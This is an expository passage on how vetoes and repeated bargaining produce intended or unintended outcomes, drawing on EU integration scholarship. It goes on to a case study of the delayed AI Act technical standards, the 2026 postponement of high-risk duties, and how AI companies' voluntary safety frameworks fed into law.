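An extra veto is most useful when a committee decides many separate projects that it will not need to revisit, and deals between some members could seriously harm the others. It works better if members can combine projects into one package, since otherwise each may wait for the others to give way. It also works better if they know roughly what each project is worth to everyone. The participants in Heidelberg could see these values on a screen, but in most negotiations a person with a veto can exaggerate their losses, much as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyers and sellers do.

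Vetoes do the most harm when conditions change often, members can't leave, and a policy continues until everyone agrees to end it. Dziuda and Loeper therefore suggest that institutions with many vetoes also use expiry dates or a fixed fallback policy.

Requiring unanimity to renew a policy as well as to adopt it creates its own danger. The United Kingdom renews its income tax every year, which is safe enough because renewal needs only a majority. If every member of Parliament had to agree, any one of them could threaten to cut off the government's largest source of revenue. It might be safer to require wide agreement to adopt a policy but only a majority to renew it. However, members who expected a majority to keep renewing the policy would again have reason to refuse to adopt it.

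Committees can usually add a veto more easily than they can remove one, because whoever holds the veto must normally consent to losing it. In the 1970s the German federal government urgently needed the *Länder* to cooperate against unemployment and inflation. According to Scharpf, it repeatedly won their agreement by giving them more money and more control over later decisions, instead of risking a confrontation over their power to block. The federal share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

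## Did nobody really intend the outcome?

A party that gets what it wants may find it useful to call the result an accident or a compromise. Sceptics therefore suspect that many supposedly unintended outcomes suited somebody powerful all along, and that scholars have not looked hard enough at who gained.

### Rules that follow strength

In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight applied this suspicion to social institutions in general. He argued that institutions are by-products of conflicts over who gets what. People try to get a good deal for themselves, without thinking about making rules for society, and the rules that emerge favour whichever side is stronger. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe recalls making a similar objection to colleagues who treated institutions as arrangements that benefit everyone.

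Suppose a shipowner and a sailor have 10 points to divide, and no custom yet says which of them gets 7 and which gets 3. If both insist on 7, the ship doesn't sail. The owner then still earns 2 points from other business, while the sailor earns nothing. Let q be the chance that the other side will refuse to give way, and d what a party earns if the talks fail. Insisting on 7 is better than accepting 3 if

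7(1 − q) + dq > 3, or q < 4/(7 − d).

The sailor gives way once q is above 4/7, or about 57%, while the owner holds out until q is above 80%. If most owners are richer than most sailors, sailors give way first in port after port, until everyone expects the owner to get 7.

In Axtell and colleagues' simulation, whether the dark or the light agents came out ahead depended on chance, whereas in this example the outcome depends on wealth. The custom is still unintended, because no owner was trying to set the terms of other people's voyages, but each owner was trying to get the 7 points. The effects of a rule may therefore not be accidental even if nobody designed it.

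Some customs don't fit this argument well. Farm tenants in southern Illinois got better terms than tenants in the north on equally good soil, even though lower wages presumably left the southern tenants with less to fall back on.

### What the governments wanted

The most detailed argument on this question is about European integration. Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), examined five major episodes between 1955 and 1991 and concluded that governments mostly knew what they were doing. In his account, each government's aims come largely from domestic economic interests. The governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Finally, they set up common institutions to make sure everyone keeps to the deal.

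The bargaining step uses the mathematician John Nash's solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Suppose two governments can share 10 points, but without an agreement the first would have 4 and the second 1. If the first gets x, the product is (x − 4)(9 − x), which is largest when x is 6.5. Each government gains 2.5 points from the deal, but the first ends up with 6.5 and the second with 3.5 because the first had the better alternative.

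The book concentrates on Britain, France and Germany, so readers often think it says the large states got their way. Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, denied that only large states have influence. A small country can also bargain hard if it has little to gain from an agreement.

His best evidence concerns Charles de Gaulle, the French president. Moravcsik reports that evidence from the time, including transcripts of cabinet meetings, favoured economic motives for de Gaulle's main European decisions by about five to one. France was producing more food than it could sell and could not afford to subsidise the surplus alone, so de Gaulle wanted access to the protected German market. Historians usually portray him as pursuing national glory, and Moravcsik could not find any book or article that attributed these decisions primarily to commerce.

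Scharpf claims that everyone had greatly underestimated the cost of the Common Agricultural Policy. Moravcsik answers that governments foresaw the surpluses. He is persuasive, since France already had surpluses when it negotiated. But a government can expect surpluses without expecting subsidies to grow as fast as they did, so the cost may still have been a surprise.

Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues (1999), in *The choice for Europe*, a set of reviews of Moravcsik's book of the same name, questioned whether he had chosen evidence and cases that favoured his theory. The choice of cases matters more here, because someone who studies only the moments when governments negotiate will naturally find governments in charge.

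### How governments lost control

Pierson's *The Path to European Integration* (1994, published as a journal article in 1996) agreed that governments probably dominate at any given moment, but argued that they lose control between treaties and gave four reasons.

One possibility is that leaders care more about the next election than about the distant future. Suppose a clause gains a government 1 point now but loses it half a point a year forever, starting in ten years. If a point next year is worth 0.95 points today, the future losses are equivalent to losing about 6 points now, so the government refuses. If a point next year is worth only 0.8 points today, the losses shrink to about 0.27 points and the government signs. It may foresee the losses and leave them to its successors.

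Another reason is that decisions in a complicated society affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict. Pierson's example is Canada, whose founders wanted a strong central government, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. They left the provinces several tasks that seemed trivial, but those tasks became important as governments took on more social policy. Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

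Governments also change their minds, often because voters replace them, and the new ones inherit agreements they would not have made. Firms and individuals plan on the assumption that the rules will last, which makes them harder to reverse.

The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that organisations learn from such surprises and redesign themselves. Pierson replied that this works much better for firms than for the European Community. A badly designed firm loses business to its rivals, but the Community has no such rivals. Its members must also agree unanimously to change a treaty, so they may be unable to correct a mistake they have noticed.

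Pierson's clearest case is equal pay. In the talks that led to the 1957 Treaty of Rome, France and Germany fought over whether members should harmonise their social policies. Germany won, and Article 119, which required equal pay for men and women doing equal work, was a concession that let France save face. The governments did not expect it to matter, and it had little effect for almost two decades.

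As women's movements grew in the 1970s, governments wanted a cheap way to respond and agreed several directives that gave the article some content. Catherine Hoskyns, who interviewed national officials, found that the negotiators had no idea how much force the directives would have. The European Court of Justice then used the article and the directives to develop detailed requirements for employers and pension schemes. An Irish parliamentary committee credited the Community with maternity leave and with ending the rule that women had to give up their jobs when they married.

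When the Court extended equal treatment to company pensions, estimates of the cost of applying the ruling retroactively in Britain reached £40 billion. The governments unanimously agreed in the Maastricht Treaty to limit that cost, but the ruling still applied to the future.

The case shows convincingly that the governments of 1957 did not intend what followed, but not that nobody did, because the Court and women's groups saw the opportunity and used it on purpose. It is also weak evidence that the outcome was unwanted. Pierson thinks the governments of his own day did not want it either, and they did become reluctant to pass more directives, but that doesn't show that every one of them would have preferred the same alternative.

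### Moravcsik's reply

Moravcsik replied in 1999 that he had tested Pierson's predictions on his own cases and found little support for them. He argued that most of the important later changes were "foreseen, indeed intentional". For example, governments opened their markets partly to create large exporters, which then supported open markets. He also said that his theory covered major bargains between governments, not gradual legal or administrative change.

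That limit leaves out most of the equal-pay story. Pierson had also quoted an earlier article in which Moravcsik accepted that the Court's decisions went beyond what most governments had foreseen or wanted. The two men hardly differ on this case, but they disagree about how often such cases occur and how much they matter compared with the treaties.

In 2018, Moravcsik argued that governments are seldom stuck for long. They have created summits that set the agenda, committees that supervise the Commission, and arrangements that let individual countries opt out. He treated the euro as the great exception. Some governments joined for lower interest rates and Germany for a more competitive currency, and they got what they wanted. By 2018, he found it hard to name a country that would choose to join again, although none had left.

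Pierson and Moravcsik both overestimated how hard it is to leave the EU. Pierson thought in 1994 that leaving had become virtually unthinkable, but Britain left in 2020. Moravcsik thought in 2018 that Britain would probably stay in the common market for goods in practice, but only Northern Ireland did.

### Recording what each side wants

Pierson complained that, after the event, a scholar can almost always think of preferences that make a result look intended. A scholar can just as easily make a result look accidental by quoting politicians who regret it. To avoid both mistakes, a researcher needs to find out what each party wanted without inferring it from the outcome.

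Even a document from before the deal can mislead, because negotiators bluff. At Maastricht in 1991, governments had backed an ambitious draft on social policy because they expected Britain to eventually accept a version with almost no content. John Major's government rejected every version. To save the conference, the other eleven governments adopted the ambitious draft among themselves, which bound some that had supported it only as a bargaining position. A researcher who had only the draft would conclude that all eleven got what they wanted.

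Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, in *The European Union Decides* (2006), tried to measure aims systematically for ordinary EU laws. Experts close to the negotiations identified the controversial issues in each proposal. For each issue, they used a scale from 0 to 100 to show which result each government, the Commission and the European Parliament had most favoured before the decision. On a proposal about product guarantees, for example, 0 might stand for one year and 100 for five. The experts also rated how much each actor cared about the issue. Some decisions were still pending when the experts were interviewed, but where they already knew the result, it may have affected their memory of what each side had wanted.

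The first round covered 66 proposals. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud, 2021) brought the total to 141 proposals and 363 issues from 1999 to 2019. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) added 113 issues from the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, when it passed the AI Act. The study drew on documents, amendments and interviews with 119 experts. It also mapped the Parliament's party groups separately, which partly answers Allison's objection to treating an institution as one person.

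### Which models predict best

Researchers have used the data to compare many models of bargaining. One of the simplest, the *compromise model*, predicts an average of the actors' positions, weighted by their power and by how much they care. If p is an actor's position, s how much it cares and c its power, the predicted result is

Σcsp / Σcs,

where Σ means the sum over all actors. Suppose three equally powerful governments want 0, 40 and 100, and care 20, 50 and 80 points' worth. The simple average is about 47, but the model predicts about 67 because the government at 100 cares most.

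The weighted average is close to Nash's bargaining solution when everyone badly wants to avoid ending without an agreement. Suppose an actor's gain from a result x is F − s(x − p)², where F is the loss from failing to agree, p is the result the actor prefers and s is how much the actor cares about the issue. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, here weighted by each actor's power c. If F is very large, this is almost the same as minimising the sum of cs(x − p)², which the weighted average does exactly.

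Other models start from the formal procedure, such as who may make proposals and how many votes a law needs. According to *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error*, previous studies found these procedural models less accurate than the compromise model. One possible reason is that they underestimate how much everyone wants to avoid failure. Another is that governments rarely outvote each other even when the rules allow it. Moravcsik explains this restraint partly by the fact that governments bargain repeatedly, so one that outvotes an unhappy partner today may be the unhappy one next time.

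The compromise model's lead is probably real, but it is less secure than a simple ranking suggests. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), argued that errors in the experts' placements are large enough to make most of the models indistinguishable. *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* replied that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how governments' preferences are distributed.

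### What a result near the average means

If results usually fall near the average, many of them are nobody's first choice. They are unintended only in the weak sense that the 48-byte cell was, and they may be the best deal the parties could get.

Predicting the average can also produce a fairly low error without explaining much. Suppose results are equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100. A rule that always predicts 50 is exactly right a third of the time and misses by about 33 points on average. A rival model that predicts the exact result 45% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, misses by about 37 points on average, even though it explains more about which result occurs.

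A result near the average can also be inefficient. Suppose two equally powerful governments disagree completely about two issues, with the first wanting 0 on each and the second wanting 100. For every point the result is from its position, a government's utility falls by 3 on the issue it cares about more and by 1 on the other.

| Result | First issue | Second issue | Cost to each government |
|---|---|---|---|
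| Weighted average | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| Each wins the issue it cares about more | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The compromise model could predict the result on both issues perfectly even though both governments would have preferred a trade. Checking one issue at a time would not reveal this missed opportunity.

A close match between a government's position and the result doesn't prove that the government had influence, either. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) compares models using a distinction between power and luck. A government that always wants what most of the others want will usually be satisfied, however weak it is, so sceptics who infer control from success can easily mistake luck for power.

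An average also can't explain a result outside the range of the original positions. Pierson describes European workplace safety rules that were often stricter than those of any member state. He attributes this partly to committees of specialists who combined the best practices of several countries under loose supervision from their governments. The example is suggestive but not decisive, because a government's existing law is not always the law it wants.

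Most tests also leave out how the parties reached the result. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, pointed out that several models describe how actors shift their positions during talks, but that researchers had tested them only on final results. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* adds that the models differ over whether an issue is a single game or part of a repeated one. The data record a law's terms when the EU adopts it, so they don't show how a court might interpret it 20 years later, which was Pierson's main concern.

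### A test for unintended outcomes

A researcher who wants to show that repeated bargaining led to a result that no party intended or wanted should look for four things:

1. records from before the talks that show what each party wanted and how it ranked the other likely results
2. a result that matches none of those aims
3. an available alternative that every party ranked higher
4. a mechanism that the researcher can trace step by step from the aims to the result.

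Confidential instructions and minutes are better evidence of what the parties intended than opening bids are, as the Maastricht draft shows. The records should also cover everyone who could shape the result, including courts and officials. Only the claim that the result was unwanted requires a better alternative, which must have been possible under the same rules and with the information people had at the time.

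| Case | Aims recorded beforehand | Result that no party aimed for | Alternative that all preferred | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-byte cell | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Splitting the difference |
| Equal pay | Yes, for the governments of 1957 | Yes, among those governments | Not shown | Directives and court rulings |
| Maastricht social policy | Mostly bargaining positions | Unclear | No, because Britain refused the weaker version | A bargaining draft became the deal |
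| The euro | Yes | No | Perhaps in hindsight, but not when they signed | High cost of leaving |

None of the four passes completely, and the answer for the euro depends on which date the researcher chooses.

Different mechanisms should leave different evidence. If members traded votes, the record should show pairs of them voting against their own recorded preferences on each other's motions. If fear of the next negotiation blocked a deal, the parties should have voiced worries about repeal or asked for an expiry date. If they followed a convention, they should have appealed to what others had accepted before.

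Lock-in is harder to detect. Failed attempts to reverse a policy are good evidence of it, but Pierson warned that people often stop proposing an alternative once it seems hopeless. If nobody is proposing a change, the parties may be content with the policy or may have given up on changing it. To tell which, the researcher needs records of what they privately wanted.

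## European standards for the AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems still did not apply in December 2026. Legislators had postponed them, citing among their reasons that the technical standards firms were supposed to follow were not ready in time. The postponement resulted from two linked negotiations, one among experts on a standards committee and the other among legislators.

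### How the law relies on standards

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use, such as hiring, education, policing or migration, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. Legislators left the details to technical standards, as they have generally done in EU product law since 1985.

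The Commission requested these standards from two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). When they finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, any firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Firms may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements themselves. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

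### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, report that it has more than 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. The experts come from more than 20 countries and work for large and small firms, universities, consumer groups and other organisations. National standards bodies appoint them. Since a 2022 change in EU law, only those national bodies may take formal decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes in a third standards body, ETSI, and gave ETSI only a secondary role in the work on AI.

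Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, says that a few large technology companies still dominate JTC 21. In response, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large firm can pay someone to attend meetings for years. The Commission lists long procedures and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for the bodies that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

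Experts draft the standards in five working groups. They work by consensus, which requires only that no important group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. A draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment, and normally to a formal vote of the national bodies. No delegation has a formal veto, but determined objectors can hold up a draft for a long time. The Commission comes closer to having a veto. Its officials attend as observers without a vote, but a standard gives no presumption of compliance unless the Commission cites it.

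### Two missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act was not final until summer 2024, so for about a year the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, how they fitted together and what each one covered.

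The committee could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable. Hennessy and Mügge explain that the standard addresses risks to an organisation's operations, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee had to write a different standard, using the international one as a starting point.

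The April deadline passed, and in June 2025 the Commission issued a new request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, gives the new deadline as August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat, gives it as August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the secretariat presented the slides in September 2025 and treated the deadline as still to come. The secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, but the duties for sensitive uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The governments therefore knew by September 2025 that firms might have to comply without any standards to follow.

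### A shortcut around consensus

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the new procedure:

1. A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments.
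3. Each draft would go to public enquiry as usual.
4. If the result of the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. They described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that every national member could still take part in the enquiry. But the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Hennessy and Mügge write that national bodies, including American and European ones, also expressed concern.

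The objectors had good reason to be wary of the promise to deal with comments later. A national body that dislikes a clause in a draft can normally press for a change before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC may publish the clause first, the Commission may cite it, and firms may build their procedures around it. Anyone who likes the clause can then resist changing it, and the first version remains in force during the dispute. This is an endogenous status quo, and the objector is in the same position as party B, which feared that it could never repeal the emergency programme. An expiry date on the first version would have made the promise more credible, but CEN and CENELEC announced none.

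### How legislators postponed the duties

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that JTC 21 held a plenary meeting in Copenhagen that week, with about 200 people registered. While it was asking legislators for more time, the Commission used the meeting to press the experts for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

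The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both had to approve the change. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, could not agree on how to treat products already covered by safety law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* dates the agreement to 7 May.

| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start |
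|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May for both, but the regulation is the more reliable source. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

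That narrow margin mattered for the bargaining because the dates legislators had agreed in 2024 would have stood if the talks had failed. Those who could accept the August start were in a strong position to demand something in return for a postponement, since those who dreaded it had reason to give way. This fits what happened between April and May, but the public record does not show who gave way or what they received.

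Under the compromise, most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time and in full, makers of machines will face much the same requirements from the same date as makers of other products, but if it is late, they may face none. The Commission may also limit particular duties for other products where existing safety law gives equal protection.

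The postponement will also have effects after December 2027. A firm that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A firm that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years, whereas under the original dates it would have had to launch before August 2026. The delay is also a clear case of an externality, because it burdens job applicants, who took part in the negotiations only through their elected representatives.

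### Which standards exist

CEN and CENELEC published their first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. The Commission had cited it in the Official Journal by the beginning of December (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so providers that follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act.

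The Parliament's briefing found that the other standards were still in development in October. A year earlier, Hennessy and Mügge had counted 40 JTC 21 projects, published or in progress, of which 31 were meant to become harmonised standards. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and refers their makers to a code of practice.

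The legislators have also given the standards bodies more to do. In the regulation's preamble, they ask the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and other safety laws. These will have to build on the AI Act standards, most of which do not yet exist.

### Why the standards were late

JTC 21's secretariat gave governments three reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many participants took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Although people responsible for a delay naturally prefer to blame the difficulty of the work, outside sources support some of this explanation.

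The Commission's review in February 2025 suggests that the drafting was hard. So does the order in which the work was finished, since the committee had an international standard to build on for quality management. But technical difficulty is hard to separate from disagreement. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of bias in AI systems. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women, but that measurement doesn't determine how large a difference is acceptable. Legislators had left much of that question open, so the committee had to deal with a political disagreement while drafting technical standards.

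The late start explains the first missed deadline well, but the later delay less well. Although the committee had existed since 2021, it had only about nine months between the Act's publication in July 2024 and the April 2025 deadline. By October 2026, 27 months after the final text was published, the experts had published one harmonised standard.

A shortage of experts is a weaker explanation, at least if it means a shortage of people, since more than 1,000 had joined. The committee seems to have lacked experienced drafters, and newcomers may have slowed it down by adding more views to reconcile. The Technical Boards chose a small group of already-active experts, which suggests that they saw the problem similarly.

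The first bargaining explanation, that wide agreement is slow when a lot of money depends on the result, may apply here. Simcoe found this by comparing many committees in the internet's standards body over a decade, but it is much harder to tell from a single committee. If consensus in the working groups had been the only obstacle, the shortcut should have produced standards quickly, but it had not produced one by October 2026. EN 18286 was probably not among the six delayed drafts, because it was only weeks from its public enquiry when the boards acted. The lack of a standard from the shortcut is only weak evidence that consensus was not the sole cause, because the small group's drafts still had to go through enquiry and the boards' own target ran to the end of the year.

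### Whether anyone wanted the delay

Late standards help a firm only if legislators respond by postponing the duties, which gives the firm more time. Otherwise the duties begin on time and the firm has to work out for itself how to comply.

For example, suppose the duties cost a firm 1 point a month, and that meeting them without a standard costs an extra 20 points in lawyers and testing. Let *p* be the chance that legislators react to late standards by postponing the duties for 16 months. The firm gains from late standards if

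16*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 20/36, or about 56%. Before November 2025, a firm that slowed the committee down on purpose would have been taking a considerable gamble. It would be less of a gamble now. The new dates are fixed in law and do not depend on the standards, which should discourage stalling, but everyone has seen legislators move the dates once. Each postponement makes the next one easier to expect, and so makes slow work more attractive to anyone who dislikes the duties.

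No public evidence shows that a firm or government deliberately held up the drafts, but this is weak reassurance because hardly any of the relevant evidence is public. The European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) notes a complaint that the public has no access to the committee's agendas, minutes or list of members. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

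Governments and the Commission contributed to the delay in more visible ways. The regulation's preamble cites late standards, the late creation of national authorities, which was the governments' own job, and the delayed availability of "common specifications". The Commission can write these specifications itself to replace missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write any and would reconsider only if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It said it valued standards that reflected agreement between industry and society. That is a respectable reason, but the decision gave objectors in JTC 21 little cause to fear that the Commission would settle the matter without them.

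### The Commission's part

Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission has interfered with the AI standards in exceptional ways. Outside consultants normally assess whether a harmonised standard matches the law. For AI, the Commission decided to use its own staff instead, and it registered seven officials as observers on JTC 21. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also commented on drafts that conflicted with the Act. The researchers treat this claim with caution because their ten interviews were off the record and the committee's work is confidential.

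They call the October 2025 measures unprecedented and say that the measures would amount to exceptional interference if the Commission's pressure led to them, but they do not establish that it did. They had finished their interviews in March 2025, seven months before the boards met. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman provides some of the missing evidence. In it, the Commission acknowledges that it urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the problems in JTC 21, but not that it proposed a small drafting group or the loss of the formal vote. Most likely, the Commission demanded speed and the boards decided how to achieve it.

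The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness, and this request became the headline of her announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The inquiry examined whether the Commission supervised the work properly, not why the standards were late or who gained, so it neither supports nor refutes the suspicion that someone wanted the delay.

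### Comparing the results with the stated aims

The test for unintended outcomes is hard to apply to JTC 21 because the parties' official statements are the only public evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

| Result | Earlier stated aim | Who later aimed for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Late standards | Delivery by April 2025, then probably August 2026 | Nobody, on the public evidence |
| Shortcut around consensus | Agreement through the usual procedure | The Technical Boards, from October 2025 |
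| Postponed duties | Start in August 2026 and August 2027 | The Commission, from November 2025 |
| Separate treatment of machinery | Direct application of the AI Act | Siemens, among others |

The delay in the standards is the best candidate for a result that nobody intended. It may also have been unwanted in the strict sense, meaning that the same standards could have been ready a year earlier and everyone would have preferred that. In that case, slow consensus would have caused the delay. But if the work needed the time, there was no better alternative, and the deadlines were a mistake of the kind Merton called error. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both probably played a part.

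The Technical Boards took the shortcut deliberately, but the members who objected to it did not intend it. Strauss's hospital fits this case better than any of the formal models, because in both cases the participants' failure to agree under one set of rules led to new rules about who decides. One difference is that the hospital staff changed their rules by bargaining among themselves, whereas the Technical Boards imposed theirs from above.

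Whether the postponement was intended depends on the year from which it is judged, as with the euro. In 2024 the legislators wrote August 2026 into the law, and two years later they deliberately changed it. At least some parties probably wanted this, since firms that dislike the duties gained from it and would not have preferred timely standards with the original dates. The postponement also does not fit the gridlock that Dziuda and Loeper describe, because the parties changed the status quo before it could take effect.

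The deal on machinery is the clearest case of a result that somebody wanted. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*, citing Politico, names Siemens among the main supporters of taking machinery out of the Act. The Commission later made the chair of Siemens's supervisory board its envoy for industrial AI, and the Ombudsman is investigating how it handled possible conflicts of interest. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports public criticism of the appointment in June 2026, a month after the deal on machinery, so the appointment is poor evidence of how that deal came about. Siemens's support for the change also does not prove that its lobbying worked.

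Vote trading might also explain the treatment of machinery. The same regulation postponed the duties, eased some burdens on medium-sized firms and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Such a package could easily include concessions that one side accepted in return for others, but the public record does not show which parts each side had opposed before the talks.

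## Safety commitments negotiated by AI companies and governments

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU relies on a code of practice instead of technical standards. The safety part of that code builds on policies that a few AI companies had written for themselves. A company that makes a voluntary promise may therefore be helping to draft a later law, whether or not it means to. Some companies have also written clauses that let them relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it.

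### How company policies became law

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on the most dangerous things its models might do. It lists capabilities that call for extra protection, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes that protection. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

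In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that leading AI companies had agreed to safety commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company decided for itself what was intolerable, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different safeguards.

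More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published frameworks and describes features the frameworks share, such as capability thresholds. A practice that a few companies had begun became an expectation for the whole industry, much as early bargains become conventions in Young's model. Unlike the bargainers in that model, these companies knew they were setting an example. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped others would draw on its policy.

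GovAI reports that the frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may rewrite it, but must publish the new version and their reasons.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to satisfy California's law and the EU code. The company still uses its older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

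The two OpenAI documents show that the law did more than copy the companies' own commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but in a weak form. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, so it has not set out detailed levels of manipulation risk as it has for cyberattacks.

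If promises tend to become law, companies have a reason to promise less. Suppose the goodwill from a promise outweighs its burden by 2 points, but the company would lose 5 points later if a law made the promise permanent. If p is the chance of such a law, the company makes the promise only if 2 is greater than 5p, so p must be below 40%. The same fear of permanence made party B refuse the emergency programme. That companies will promise less for this reason remains a prediction. Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with public goals in 2026, but the reason it gave was the behaviour of its rivals.

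### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted duties for all *foundation models*, the term then in use. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The following month, the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those above the threshold. The three governments got a code, but companies would use it to meet the binding duties those governments had opposed.

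Neither of these opening positions included a number. The Act does not explain the choice of 10^25, and the final talks were private, so each side's aims are much better documented than the origin of the figure. An American executive order of October 2023 had used a figure ten times higher, 10^26, for its own reporting rule.

That difference would not have lasted long. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 cites an estimate that training computation for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 19 months. If the trend had continued for three years after the deal, the largest models would have used about 74 times as much computation as in December 2023.

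A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including some far behind the leaders, without any new decision. This is a milder form of the lock-in that Scharpf described, because changing the threshold doesn't require a unanimous vote. The Commission can change it unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

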